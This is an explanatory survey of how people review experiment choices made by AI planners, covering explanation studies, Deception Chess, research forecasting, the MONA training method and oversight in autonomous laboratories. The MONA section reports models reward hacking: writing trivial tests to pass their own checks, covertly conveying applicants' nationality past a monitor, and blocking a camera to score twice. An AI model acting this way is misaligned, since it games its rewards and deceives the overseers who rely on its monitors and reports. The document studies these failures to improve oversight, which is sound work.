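The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only if they make the advice easier to check. Suppose, for example, that one proposal in ten is unsound, and approving it wastes two working days, or 16 hours. Approving without checking then wastes an average of 1.6 hours per proposal, so a three-hour check isn't worth doing. If the planner supplies a follow-up plan that cuts the check to half an hour, checking becomes worthwhile. But if the planner supplies a fluent paragraph that persuades the reviewer that only one proposal in fifty is unsound, the reviewer will expect to lose only about 19 minutes per proposal by not checking, and will skip even the half-hour check.

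A general promise of a more reliable campaign works like the fluent paragraph, and a stated gain for a particular run works like the follow-up plan. The egg study can't show whether reviewers would check the stated gain.

### What nine clinicians preferred

In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) asked experts which explanation they preferred, which is easier than measuring their mistakes. The decision being explained was whether to order an MRI scan for a patient who may be developing dementia. This closely resembles choosing an experiment, because the scan is expensive and its value lies in what it reveals.

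Their method, INTERPOLE, uses doctors' past orders in the records of 1,737 patients to estimate what the doctors seem to have believed about each patient and how those beliefs led to a scan. It draws each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners are normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia, and the policy as boundaries between the beliefs that usually lead to a scan and those that usually don't.

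Nine clinicians from four countries answered two questions. On how to show one patient's history, all nine preferred a path through the triangle to the latest visit alone or a full record of tests and results. On how to show the policy, seven preferred boundaries in the triangle to a reward function, which assigns values to situations and actions.

Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it most readily, so neither tested whether a clinician could spot an error. One clinician still found an error in the first question, which suggested that the scan had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician replied that worsening scores on a dementia rating scale had already done so, and that doctors order the scan to rule out other causes. Despite calling the hypothesis "false", the clinician chose the triangle as the best picture of it. A reviewer's preference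 for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that its claim is true.

Another clinician said that the triangle was the clearest picture but had the least data. The clinician added that the boundaries show how likely a scan is but not how much information it would provide. Someone reviewing a calibration run would have the same complaint, because the case for the run depends on its information value.

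INTERPOLE can estimate that value, but the survey did not cover it. In one patient's record, the third and last scans look redundant because their results hardly changed the doctors' estimated beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues calculated how those beliefs would have changed after a different result, and found that the scans had been highly informative choices. They also estimate that 19% of all the scans may have been unnecessary, because neither the actual result nor a different one would have changed the beliefs much. An auditor could use this calculation to avoid calling an experiment wasteful just because its result was unremarkable. But the calculation depends on the estimated beliefs, which may differ from what the doctors actually thought.

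### Teaching grandmasters a program's long plans

Chess is a better test of whether experts can learn to recognise a good long plan, because the best programs play it better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human examples. They searched its internal calculations for ideas that lead it to choose one sequence of moves over another and that human games seem to lack, then collected positions that illustrate each idea.

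*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, shows a position in which most players would press an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives the opponent time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage. A reviewer who judged the queen move by its immediate effect would reject it.

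The learners were four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first chose moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points between the first and last phases. The teaching failed for one of the ideas.

These gains come from very few puzzles. If the puzzles were split evenly across the three phases, each phase had 12 to 16, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer and the largest to about five. All four players saw AlphaZero's moves, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice rather than from those moves. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters would have rejected a plan that looked similar but was wrong.

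The players learned from examples of play, without a written reason for each move. A laboratory could try to train reviewers in the same way, using past campaigns in which a calibration proved useful later and others in which it didn't. This would be harder than in chess, where the rules never change, grandmasters have years of experience, and people can use a strong program to settle any disagreement about a position. A laboratory may have only twenty past calibrations to learn from, and the instrument may have changed since.

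### Choosing among honest and dishonest advisers

AlphaZero was trained to win, so the grandmasters had no reason to doubt its motives. A reviewer can't always trust a planner's motives. *Deception Chess*, an informal report posted online, describes a game in which a weak player took advice from three stronger ones. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make him lose. The player knew that some of the advice was dishonest but not who was giving it.

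The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the player's rating at roughly 800 to 900, the computer opponent's at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. Alone, the player could expect to score about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher. He won, and said he could tell that his moves were better than the ones he would have made by himself. He also found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of one. But the computer played badly, and one of the dishonest advisers thought he could have sabotaged the player if the game had lasted another 15 moves.

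Afterwards, the player thought there was a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later. A planner's record on easy proposals might mislead a reviewer in the same way.

A good argument didn't show that an adviser was honest, either. At one point, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a serious mistake and might have lost the game. One of the liars also thought it was the best move, so he invented a danger to talk the player out of it. The danger turned out to be real, and the player avoided the mistake because of the lie.

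The closest parallel to a calibration came near the end of the game. The honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he believed led to a simpler, winning position. Everyone was suspicious, and the player chose another move. The player won anyway, so the refusal did little harm. But the adviser later wondered whether he should have avoided suggesting moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. If honest planners respond to suspicion in this way, reviewers will see fewer sound investments in later experiments, and the records won't show the proposals that planners held back.

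In a second game, the player was new to chess and lost. His decisive mistake was a capture that a dishonest adviser had recommended. The honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and the player captured immediately. The advisers could rarely discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they argued from general strategy, and the honest adviser found it harder to show that his advice was better. An honest adviser would have the same difficulty with a reviewer who can't understand a plan for follow-up experiments.

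The organiser ran only these two games, and they differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't use them to estimate how often people believe the wrong adviser. They are more useful as a source of situations to include in a larger experiment.

### Forecasting which research idea will work

A reviewer without time to check a plan may judge from experience whether it sounds like it would work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgement in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) used to compare them.

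The human forecasters were 25 researchers who work on language models and related topics, five for each of five topics. They judged 45 pairs and took about nine minutes per judgement. The majority vote among the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

The experts shared some impressions, since an individual's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match 69% of the time. But these impressions didn't predict the results. Wen and colleagues report that mathematical complexity often misled the experts when the more complex idea was the less effective one. If reviewers have the same weakness, they may overrate an elaborate look-ahead plan.

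Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the accuracy to 60.0%. But Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their scores on the same 45 pairs, so the optimizer's curse applies too. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them gets about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that some of the experts could forecast well.

Wen and colleagues also built a forecasting system that combines a literature search tool with GPT-4.1, a language model they trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs. The system was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so these pairs alone are weak evidence of skill. The system's 77% accuracy on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, so the experts might also have done better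 on the rest.

The accurate version of this system learned from outcomes alone and gives a verdict without an argument. Versions trained to write out their reasoning first were right only about 48% of the time. A reviewer could use the accurate version as a second opinion but, as with a learned design policy, would get a choice without any reasoning to examine.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that, after further training, much smaller models with 8 billion parameters can beat frontier models at the same task. Some of the skill carried over to benchmarks outside language technology.

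Both studies judge an idea by how well it scores on a benchmark. A calibration produces no such score, so these datasets can't show whether people or machines can forecast a calibration's value to later runs. The experts' result is a reason to be cautious about a reviewer's general sense that a plan is promising. The study did not test more specific local knowledge, such as how often the second run goes ahead, so the result doesn't count against it.

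### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given reviewers a mixture of sound and unsound look-ahead proposals and asked them to approve or refuse each one. Such a study should be feasible, because in a simulated laboratory like the one in the calibration example, the organisers can calculate the value of every plan and so know which proposals deserve approval. Half the proposals could be useful calibrations, while the rest could calibrate a switch that affects nothing, use the last run for a calibration, or rely on an instrument that drifts too quickly.

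The organisers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of five conditions:

- the proposed setting alone
- the setting and its one-step score
- a fluent general reason
- a table of expected gains for each run
- the same table with a tool for recalculating it

The main results would be the share of sound proposals approved, the share of unsound ones refused, and the time taken. A reviewer who refused every proposal with an immediate shortfall would reject all of the calibrations, while one who trusted the planner completely would approve them all. Each would judge half of them correctly, so the experiment should report the two shares separately.

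Suppose an explanation raises the refusal rate for unsound proposals from 50% to 65%. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level takes about 170 independent judgements of unsound proposals per condition. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so more are needed. If each reviewer judges ten unsound proposals and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1, the number rises to about 320, or 32 reviewers per condition. All five conditions would need 160 people, fewer than the egg study used.

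Some of the explanations should contain errors, such as a gain calculated for a switch that doesn't affect the reading. Otherwise the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance on the explanations. The experiment would also be worth repeating with people who run real instruments. They may notice problems that online volunteers would miss, but they may also have less time to look.

A single session would still not show how reviewers judge proposals once they have come to trust a planner. To test that, the organisers could give some reviewers a long series of sound proposals before the first unsound one, and compare their refusal rate with that of reviewers who see one early.

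## Training systems on an overseer's forecast of usefulness

Reviewers usually see a proposal only after the planner has settled on it, but human judgement can also be used earlier, while the system is still learning what to propose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system learns only from the reward for its next step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step looks for the future. Any planning further ahead has to come from the overseer. The method is meant for AI systems in general, and the paper doesn't test it on experimental design.

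### How the training differs

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. In state *s*, it favours the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected value of [γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps, and γ is the discount factor. MONA puts the overseer's approval in place of the later rewards, so it favours the action with the highest value of

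*r*(*s*, *a*) + approval(*s*, *a*)

The software records whole episodes as usual, splits them into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard update on those steps. The system still acts over many steps, but a reward at step five no longer reinforces what it did at step one.

The purpose is to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that take several steps, where at least two steps earn the reward only in combination. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have stopped. Like a calibration, blocking the camera earns nothing now but makes a later reward possible. Ordinary training strengthens both if that reward arrives. MONA strengthens neither unless the overseer approves, so the overseer can fail to recognise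 a bad plan and still not reinforce it, as long as they see no particular merit in its first step.

This works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits until the end of the episode and approves every step that led to a high reward, the approval stands in for the later rewards, and the second formula reduces to the first. The overseer may take as long as they like over the forecast but must make it without seeing how the plan turned out. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest using prediction markets and whole research projects to make the forecast.

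### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three simulated tasks. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to rate how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500, and each method had ten training runs.

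With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If the task is to count something in a list, the model tests only the empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then writes code that always returns zero. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on tests that the model had not written.

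Filan asked why the model trained with MONA avoided trivial tests, since they are as correct as any others and should earn the same rating. Lindner thought the rating model probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, without being instructed to. Lindner's team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the incentive to write good ones may have come from the rater, and in a laboratory it would have to come from the overseer.

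The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarised the application, and a monitor deducted up to 1 point for references to nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone, earning +1 if its decision matched the correct label and −1 if it didn't. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the label every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

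With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality in ways the monitor missed, and scored above 0.4. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its decisions became much less accurate. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it. Each method had five training runs.

The third task was a game on a 4×4 grid, in which an agent gets 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step that doesn't score. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the first. The approval for each step equalled the expected future reward, from that point, of a policy that pushes in only one box. That policy would never exploit a blocked camera, so blocking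 it earned no approval.

Here Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon, the number of steps of reward that training took into account, from one to the full 50. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. Once the horizon was long enough for training to connect blocking the camera with the extra points, the agent began to block it. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so and left the camera alone. Lindner put this range at roughly 5 to 15 steps and said that the errors did less harm than he had expected.

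All three tasks were built to make hacking easy to observe. The coding prompt said that the model was a bad programmer, because otherwise the model would have had little left to learn. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a real coding agent this way, and that realistic demonstrations were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

### An application to the calibration example

The rest of this subsection applies the scheme to experiments and does not report results from the paper. Let the immediate reward be the one-step EIG, and let the approval be the overseer's forecast, in bits, of what the remaining runs will gain. A proposed design *a* then beats the greedy choice *g* only if

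approval(*a*) − approval(*g*) > EIG(*g*) − EIG(*a*)

This is the reviewer's test for a low-scoring proposal, but it uses the overseer's forecast instead of the computed later payoff. If the overseer sees no later use for the design, the left-hand side can't be positive, so the system learns not to propose it.

In the calibration example with two runs, the overseer knows that a precise reading will settle the hypothesis once the polarity is known. They forecast 1 bit after a calibration and 0.182 bits after a crude reading. Adding the first run's own EIG gives totals of 1 and 0.461 bits, so the system learns to calibrate first. For the second run, the precise reading has the highest EIG and needs no approval.

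The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. If the overseer is right about the crude reading, any forecast above 0.461 bits for the calibration leads to the same choice as the true value, which is more than twice as large. Random errors also tend to cancel out if the overseer rates many similar proposals, but a fixed belief that calibrations waste time does not. The forecast must also depend on how many runs remain, or the system will learn to use the last run on a calibration.

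Now suppose the reference material has run out, so nobody can do the usual calibration. The planner's model predicts that a reading of the empty sample holder at an unusual temperature also reveals the polarity, an effect the staff don't know about. The overseer sees no use for an empty holder, so the overseer forecasts that the reading won't be useful.

| First run | EIG | Overseer's forecast | Sum used in training | True total |
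|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude reading | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Usual calibration (if available) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty holder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is off by 0.001 because of rounding. Without the reference material, the system takes two crude readings and the laboratory loses 0.539 bits. A look-ahead planner or a design policy trained on the score of whole campaigns would find the better plan. As long as the usual calibration is available, the laboratory loses nothing from the overseer's ignorance, because the calibration serves the same purpose.

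The "true total" is correct only if the effect exists. If it doesn't, the holder reading matches the polarity half the time by chance, and the precise reading that follows is worthless. A laboratory that is 75% sure of the effect has a 12.5% chance of getting the polarity wrong, and at about that level of risk, calibrating stops being better than taking two crude readings. The overseer is therefore wrong to refuse if the effect is well established, but sensible to refuse if the only evidence for it is the planner's own model.

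The staff could settle the question by measuring the empty holder on an instrument whose polarity they know. If the effect is real, the overseer can forecast its usefulness from then on, and further training will teach the system to propose it.

### What approval offers in place of an explanation

A policy trained on whole campaigns may propose measuring the empty holder because doing so raised the final score during training, and nobody may be able to say how. With MONA, a reviewer has some reason to expect that a person could name a use for a low-scoring proposal, since training strengthened such proposals only when an overseer thought they were useful. If the laboratory stores the forecasts with their reasons, the reviewer can look up similar cases. The record for a calibration might be "1 bit from a precise reading in the next run".

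This is weaker than a follow-up plan for the proposal itself, because the system may apply what it learned from the overseer's ratings in training to a new case where the same reason doesn't hold. Farquhar and colleagues also stress that the method offers no guarantee. It removes the incentive to learn a multi-step hack, but a system could still find the first step by accident or carry over a habit from earlier training.

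The need for approval also depends on what counts as a step. If the laboratory treats a calibration and the precise reading after it as a single step, that step has an EIG of 1 bit and needs no forecast. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, but no larger, because a longer step leaves more room for hacking within it. They also describe a version that counts reward over several steps and uses approval only for what comes after.

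Taking more steps into account doesn't always help. In an example that Lindner described to Filan, one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other brings −1, 10 and −100. Looking one or three steps ahead leads to the first path, which totals 91. Looking two steps ahead leads to the second, which totals −91.

### Plans the overseer cannot foresee

The empty holder illustrates the most obvious objection, that the overseer's foresight limits the system's performance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained with MONA to learn.

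They do prove a minimum for the system's performance. If the approval equals the reward an expert would collect from then on, the trained system does at least as well as the expert, provided training finds the best action in every state. If the approval equals the reward the best possible plan would collect from then on, the system's plan is the best possible.

The first guarantee can help very little with calibrations. Suppose two switches each need calibrating and the expert always follows the greedy rule. The approval then undervalues the first calibration, for the same reason that rollouts with a greedy default rule do. With three runs available, the system learns to take three crude readings, as the expert would have done, and misses the plan worth 1 bit. An overseer's approval can teach the system to start calibrating only if the overseer foresees both calibrations and the reading that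 follows.

Lindner's main reply to Filan was that judging ideas is easier than inventing them. He often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself, so a system trained on such judgements could become better at research than its overseers. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought that such training might produce even move 37, because expert commentators seemed to understand it once they saw it. He added that some opening moves that programs discovered make sense only after about ten more moves. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player.

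That experiment would directly measure how much is lost, but Go players get far better feedback on their judgement than most researchers do. In a study by Wen and colleagues, experts comparing research ideas picked the better one about half the time, so recognising a great proposal may be harder than it feels. Lindner's reply is more convincing for a calibration, where the overseer only has to see which later reading depends on it.

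### Approval for what only looks promising

MONA still rewards the system for making a single step look good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their analysis of incentives shows that the system gains from influencing the approval for its current step. Letting the system explain each step before the overseer decides could help with a case like the empty holder, but they warn that this also makes single-step reward hacking more likely, because the system can then earn approval with a persuasive explanation.

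Filan raised a subtler problem from an essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer may foresee a good result without noticing the bad way it comes about. Filan said that an overseer who foresees no payoff doesn't approve, and one who foresees both the payoff and how it arises can reject it, but one who foresees only the payoff will approve, and the system learns the hack. Lindner agreed that this would defeat the method. He said it could happen with prediction markets, for example, since some traders might foresee the high reward without caring where it came from. He expected it to be uncommon with a person's own judgement, because the first steps of a hack tend to look strange and a system would have to find them by chance. Neither had data on how common it is.

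In experiments, the risk arises when an overseer relies on a figure they can't explain. If the planner forecasts 1 bit of information from a later reading and the overseer copies that number into the approval, any mistake in the planner's model will carry over into the training.

A system can also learn to keep preparing if the overseer's approval is too generous. Suppose the overseer forecasts 1 bit after any calibration as long as another run remains. Once the polarity is known, a second calibration scores 0 bits immediately plus 1 forecast, while the precise reading scores 1 immediately plus 0 forecast. The two tie, and with a forecast of 1.1 bits the system would calibrate repeatedly until the last run. Training on whole campaigns doesn't reward this, because the hypothesis can yield its 1 bit only once. The problem also disappears if the overseer checks which calibrations have already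 been done and forecasts 0 bits for the second one.

### Approval that depends on results

Overseers could avoid many of these mistakes by checking what happens after each kind of step, but this brings back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to calibration.

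| How the overseer arrives at approval | Example for a calibration |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | "I would take a precise reading next." |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues | "The system will probably need the polarity." |
| Asks a stronger predictor | A panel of instrument experts forecasts the gain. |
| Finishes the task themselves and uses the reward | A technician completes simulated campaigns. |
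| Lets the system finish in a simulator | The planner completes simulated campaigns. |
| Lets the system finish in reality | The laboratory scores completed campaigns. |

The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning again. The main comparisons on the two language tasks used the second kind of approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried something close to the fourth kind on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The decisions depended on nationality again, even though the training horizon was still only one step.

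Simulated campaigns are the standard way to value a plan of experiments, and running them would have revealed the empty holder. Using them to check one finished plan is different from using them as approval in training. A system trained on thousands of simulated scores can learn to favour plans whose value the simulator overestimates, much as the plan with the highest estimate tends to be overrated. Even with a perfect simulator, this approval would give the system the same incentives as ordinary training, and those are harmless only if the score measures exactly what the laboratory wants.

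A laboratory that audits whether promised gains arrived can use the findings to correct the planner's model or to stop using the planner. But if it bases its approval of the earlier steps on the audit scores, it is training the system on outcomes, and the system can learn to do well in the audit in ways nobody foresaw.

### Replacing the ideal overseer

In the grid game, approval came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour, but in practice a person or a learned model would have to supply it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this difference. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, whereas Farquhar and colleagues published their paper in peer-reviewed conference proceedings.

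Heath built software that trains the grid agent with interchangeable kinds of approval:

- *Oracle* approval comes from the policy that knows the right behaviour.
- *Noisy* approval adds random errors to the oracle's values.
- *Misspecified* approval comes from an oracle that is wrong in a systematic way.
- *Learned* approval comes from two statistical models trained on sample games. One predicts the probability of the intended behaviour, the other predicts the probability of a hack, and the approval is the difference.

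A further version of the learned approval adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

Heath used the original project's released results for the comparison with ordinary training. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With oracle approval, the agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. In Heath's own runs, the best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

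An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath makes this point too. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might make the agent competent, or might cause the hacking to return. The statistical models were also very simple, and their approval may have been too uninformative to teach the agent anything.

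The difference between noisy and misspecified approval probably matters most for a laboratory. Lindner told Filan that random noise is fairly benign because it is unlikely to reward the first step of a hack consistently. Systematic bias could be worse, and he regarded its effect as an open question. An overseer who always undervalues preparation, or who approves of anything that sounds rigorous, is biased in this sense.

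Heath lists automated science among the areas where the method is worth testing. A system that optimises for publishable results could learn to collect data selectively, stop when the numbers look good and then reword the hypothesis. An overseer who approves experiments for reaching statistical significance would reward this behaviour. An overseer who approves only what follows a registered plan would prevent it, but Heath warns that this may be too strict for the system to discover anything. For a calibration, the plan could register the reading that should follow each possible polarity, which would commit the laboratory to using the result, whatever it turned out to be.

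## Reviewing experiment choices in laboratories and clinical trials

In published accounts of autonomous laboratories, people rarely forecast what each experiment will be worth to later ones. They mostly judge measurements the instrument has already made, or approve limits for a whole campaign and leave the individual runs to the software. Clinical trials of new drugs are stricter in one respect, because many protocols state the next step for each possible result before treatment begins.

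### Scoring measurements that already exist

Bayesian optimisation usually needs a single number from each experiment, but many instruments produce a spectrum. Laboratories therefore write a short program that reduces the spectrum to, for example, the position of its highest peak. If the spectrum is mostly noise or has an unexpected second peak, the program still returns a number, and the optimiser uses that number to choose the next experiment.

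In *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024) describe a remedy developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A second statistical model predicts the quality of the raw data at each setting, and the optimiser may choose only settings where the predicted quality is above a threshold.

In one simulation, a person supplied the quality scores. The settings ran from 0 to 1, and the spectra between 0.3 and 0.6 contained random distortions to represent something unanticipated. After every nine runs, the person scored their spectra from 1 to 10. The next runs could use only settings where the second model predicted a score above 3. After 50 runs, the second model placed the distorted region between 0.3 and 0.59, and the optimiser estimated the true curve better than a version without the second model did.

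The person in this scheme rates data on a screen without having to forecast anything. This makes the task manageable, but nobody assesses whether an experiment will help later ones as promised. In the calibration example, someone who rates results by how much they show about the hypothesis could reasonably give the calibration a 2, and the second model would then steer the optimiser away from calibrating. A laboratory that uses such scores should rate preparatory runs separately.

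A low score is also hard to correct later. Once the optimiser avoids a region, few new spectra come from there, so the prediction that led it to avoid the region goes untested. Occasionally running an experiment in that region would help.

Harris and colleagues also replayed data from a real campaign that grew thin films by varying pressure, temperature and two laser energies. They aimed to map how film quality depends on all four settings, using 200 runs out of 50,625 possible combinations. The version with quality scores came close to the reference map. Random selection did worse, and the standard optimiser did worst. It always chose the settings where its model was most uncertain, and it spent almost all of its runs at high pressure. A reviewer could have recomputed every choice and found no mistake, although the campaign was producing very little information.

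The scores in this replay came from a model fitted to an earlier ranking of 108 spectra, not from a person scoring during the run. The reference map was itself the final model from the original campaign. The result supports the method on one dataset but doesn't show how well a tired operator would score spectra.

In other work from the same laboratory, *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (Biswas, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a microscope operator decided what the instrument should look for by voting spectra up or down. The software averaged the approved spectra into a target and searched the sample for places with similar spectra. In a test on recorded data, the operator voted on the first 10 spectra. The software then chose the next 200 measurements alone, and nothing it found could change the target.

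A newer method keeps the person involved for longer. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, ask the operator to compare each new spectrum with the best one so far and a few others. A *Bradley–Terry model* turns these choices into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the operator would prefer one spectrum to the other. The model then starts voting in the operator's place, using the score of the most similar earlier spectrum to judge each new one. The operator periodically checks the unreviewed votes and reverses the wrong ones.

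The substitute is least reliable for a spectrum unlike any before it, because it judges each spectrum by its nearest neighbour. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which the model compares familiar patterns accurately and people teach it new ones. An auditor can also use the periodic check to track how often the operator reverses the substitute's votes. If reversals rise from 2 of 40 in one batch to 12 of 40 in the next, the second batch probably contains something new, and the substitute should stop voting for a while.

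### Approving limits for a whole campaign

Language models now choose experiments too. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Toronto that searched for the best way to make a dye. Chemists had prepared a plate with 28 small wells, 24 with different reaction conditions and four with controls. The agent, a language model with access to laboratory software, chose which well to measure next and interpreted each result.

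A researcher approved the campaign once. The approval covered the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the sample volume, the number of injections (one measurement each) and the wells the agent could use. Within these limits, the agent needed no approval for individual runs. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

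Software checked each request before it reached the instrument. Out of 465 tool calls, it refused or deferred 12:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |

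These checks all concern permission, duplication or the state of the instrument, and none considers whether a measurement was worth making. Liu and colleagues also point out that the checks don't assess chemical hazards.

The same kind of software could enforce a few rules about preparation. It could refuse a calibration when no run remains, or a second calibration before any reading has used the first. It could alert the researcher when a request names a follow-up reading but the next request is for something else. The software would need only the queue and the campaign record to apply these rules, so they would work even if nobody understood the planner.

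The limits were easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without approval.

Another 12 injections didn't count towards the limit. The agent had measured 11 wells before the researcher approved the campaign, and the laboratory ran one solvent blank while developing the method. There may be good reasons to leave preparation out of a budget, but doing so distorts an audit of experiments whose only purpose is preparation. If the laboratory in the calibration example doesn't count its calibrations, the plan appears to deliver 1 bit from one run.

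Changing the injection limit can also change what the agent does. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the agent against the recorded data in 23 simulated campaigns, with limits from 1 to 28 injections. It found the best well in all 14 campaigns that allowed at least eight, typically at about the seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. But in the one campaign that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at injection 21. One campaign isn't much evidence, but it makes sense that the number of remaining runs affects the choice of the next one. A reviewer who raises the limit should therefore ask for a new plan.

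Liu and colleagues compared the agent only with random selection, so these simulations don't show that it planned ahead. A greedy rule might have found the best well just as quickly.

Some systems require approval before each experiment. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) gives the example of CRISPR-GPT, which includes expert validation as a step in designing gene-editing experiments. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that ranks systems by autonomy, describes a similar requirement in AutoLabs, a program that writes protocols for laboratory hardware. The survey puts AutoLabs below its third level of autonomy because of this requirement, whereas human monitoring and an emergency stop don't necessarily lower a system's level. This is a fair way to define autonomy, but it gives developers who want a higher ranking a reason to remove the approval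 step.

In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a language model sets up a Bayesian optimisation campaign and an ordinary program runs the repetitive part. The language model takes over again only when the results need interpreting or the campaign needs revising. In a five-day chemistry campaign, this arrangement raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. A reviewer could recompute the routine choices from their scores and spend most of the time on the revisions. If calibration was not among the optimiser's options, it would appear as a revision, and the reviewer would examine it closely.

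### Reasons in the laboratory notebook

The largest campaign of this kind combined OpenAI's GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make protein more cheaply with cell extracts instead of living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

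Each design had to fit a schema, a machine-readable form that specifies the layout, controls, repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check. Smith and colleagues found only two plates with fundamental flaws among those they ran. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume and overfilled the wells, and the team changed the schema to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose as added reagents. The design passed because the robots could mix these, but the wells produced no protein. A rate of two in 480 is impressive, but it leaves out plates that ran as intended and taught the team very little.

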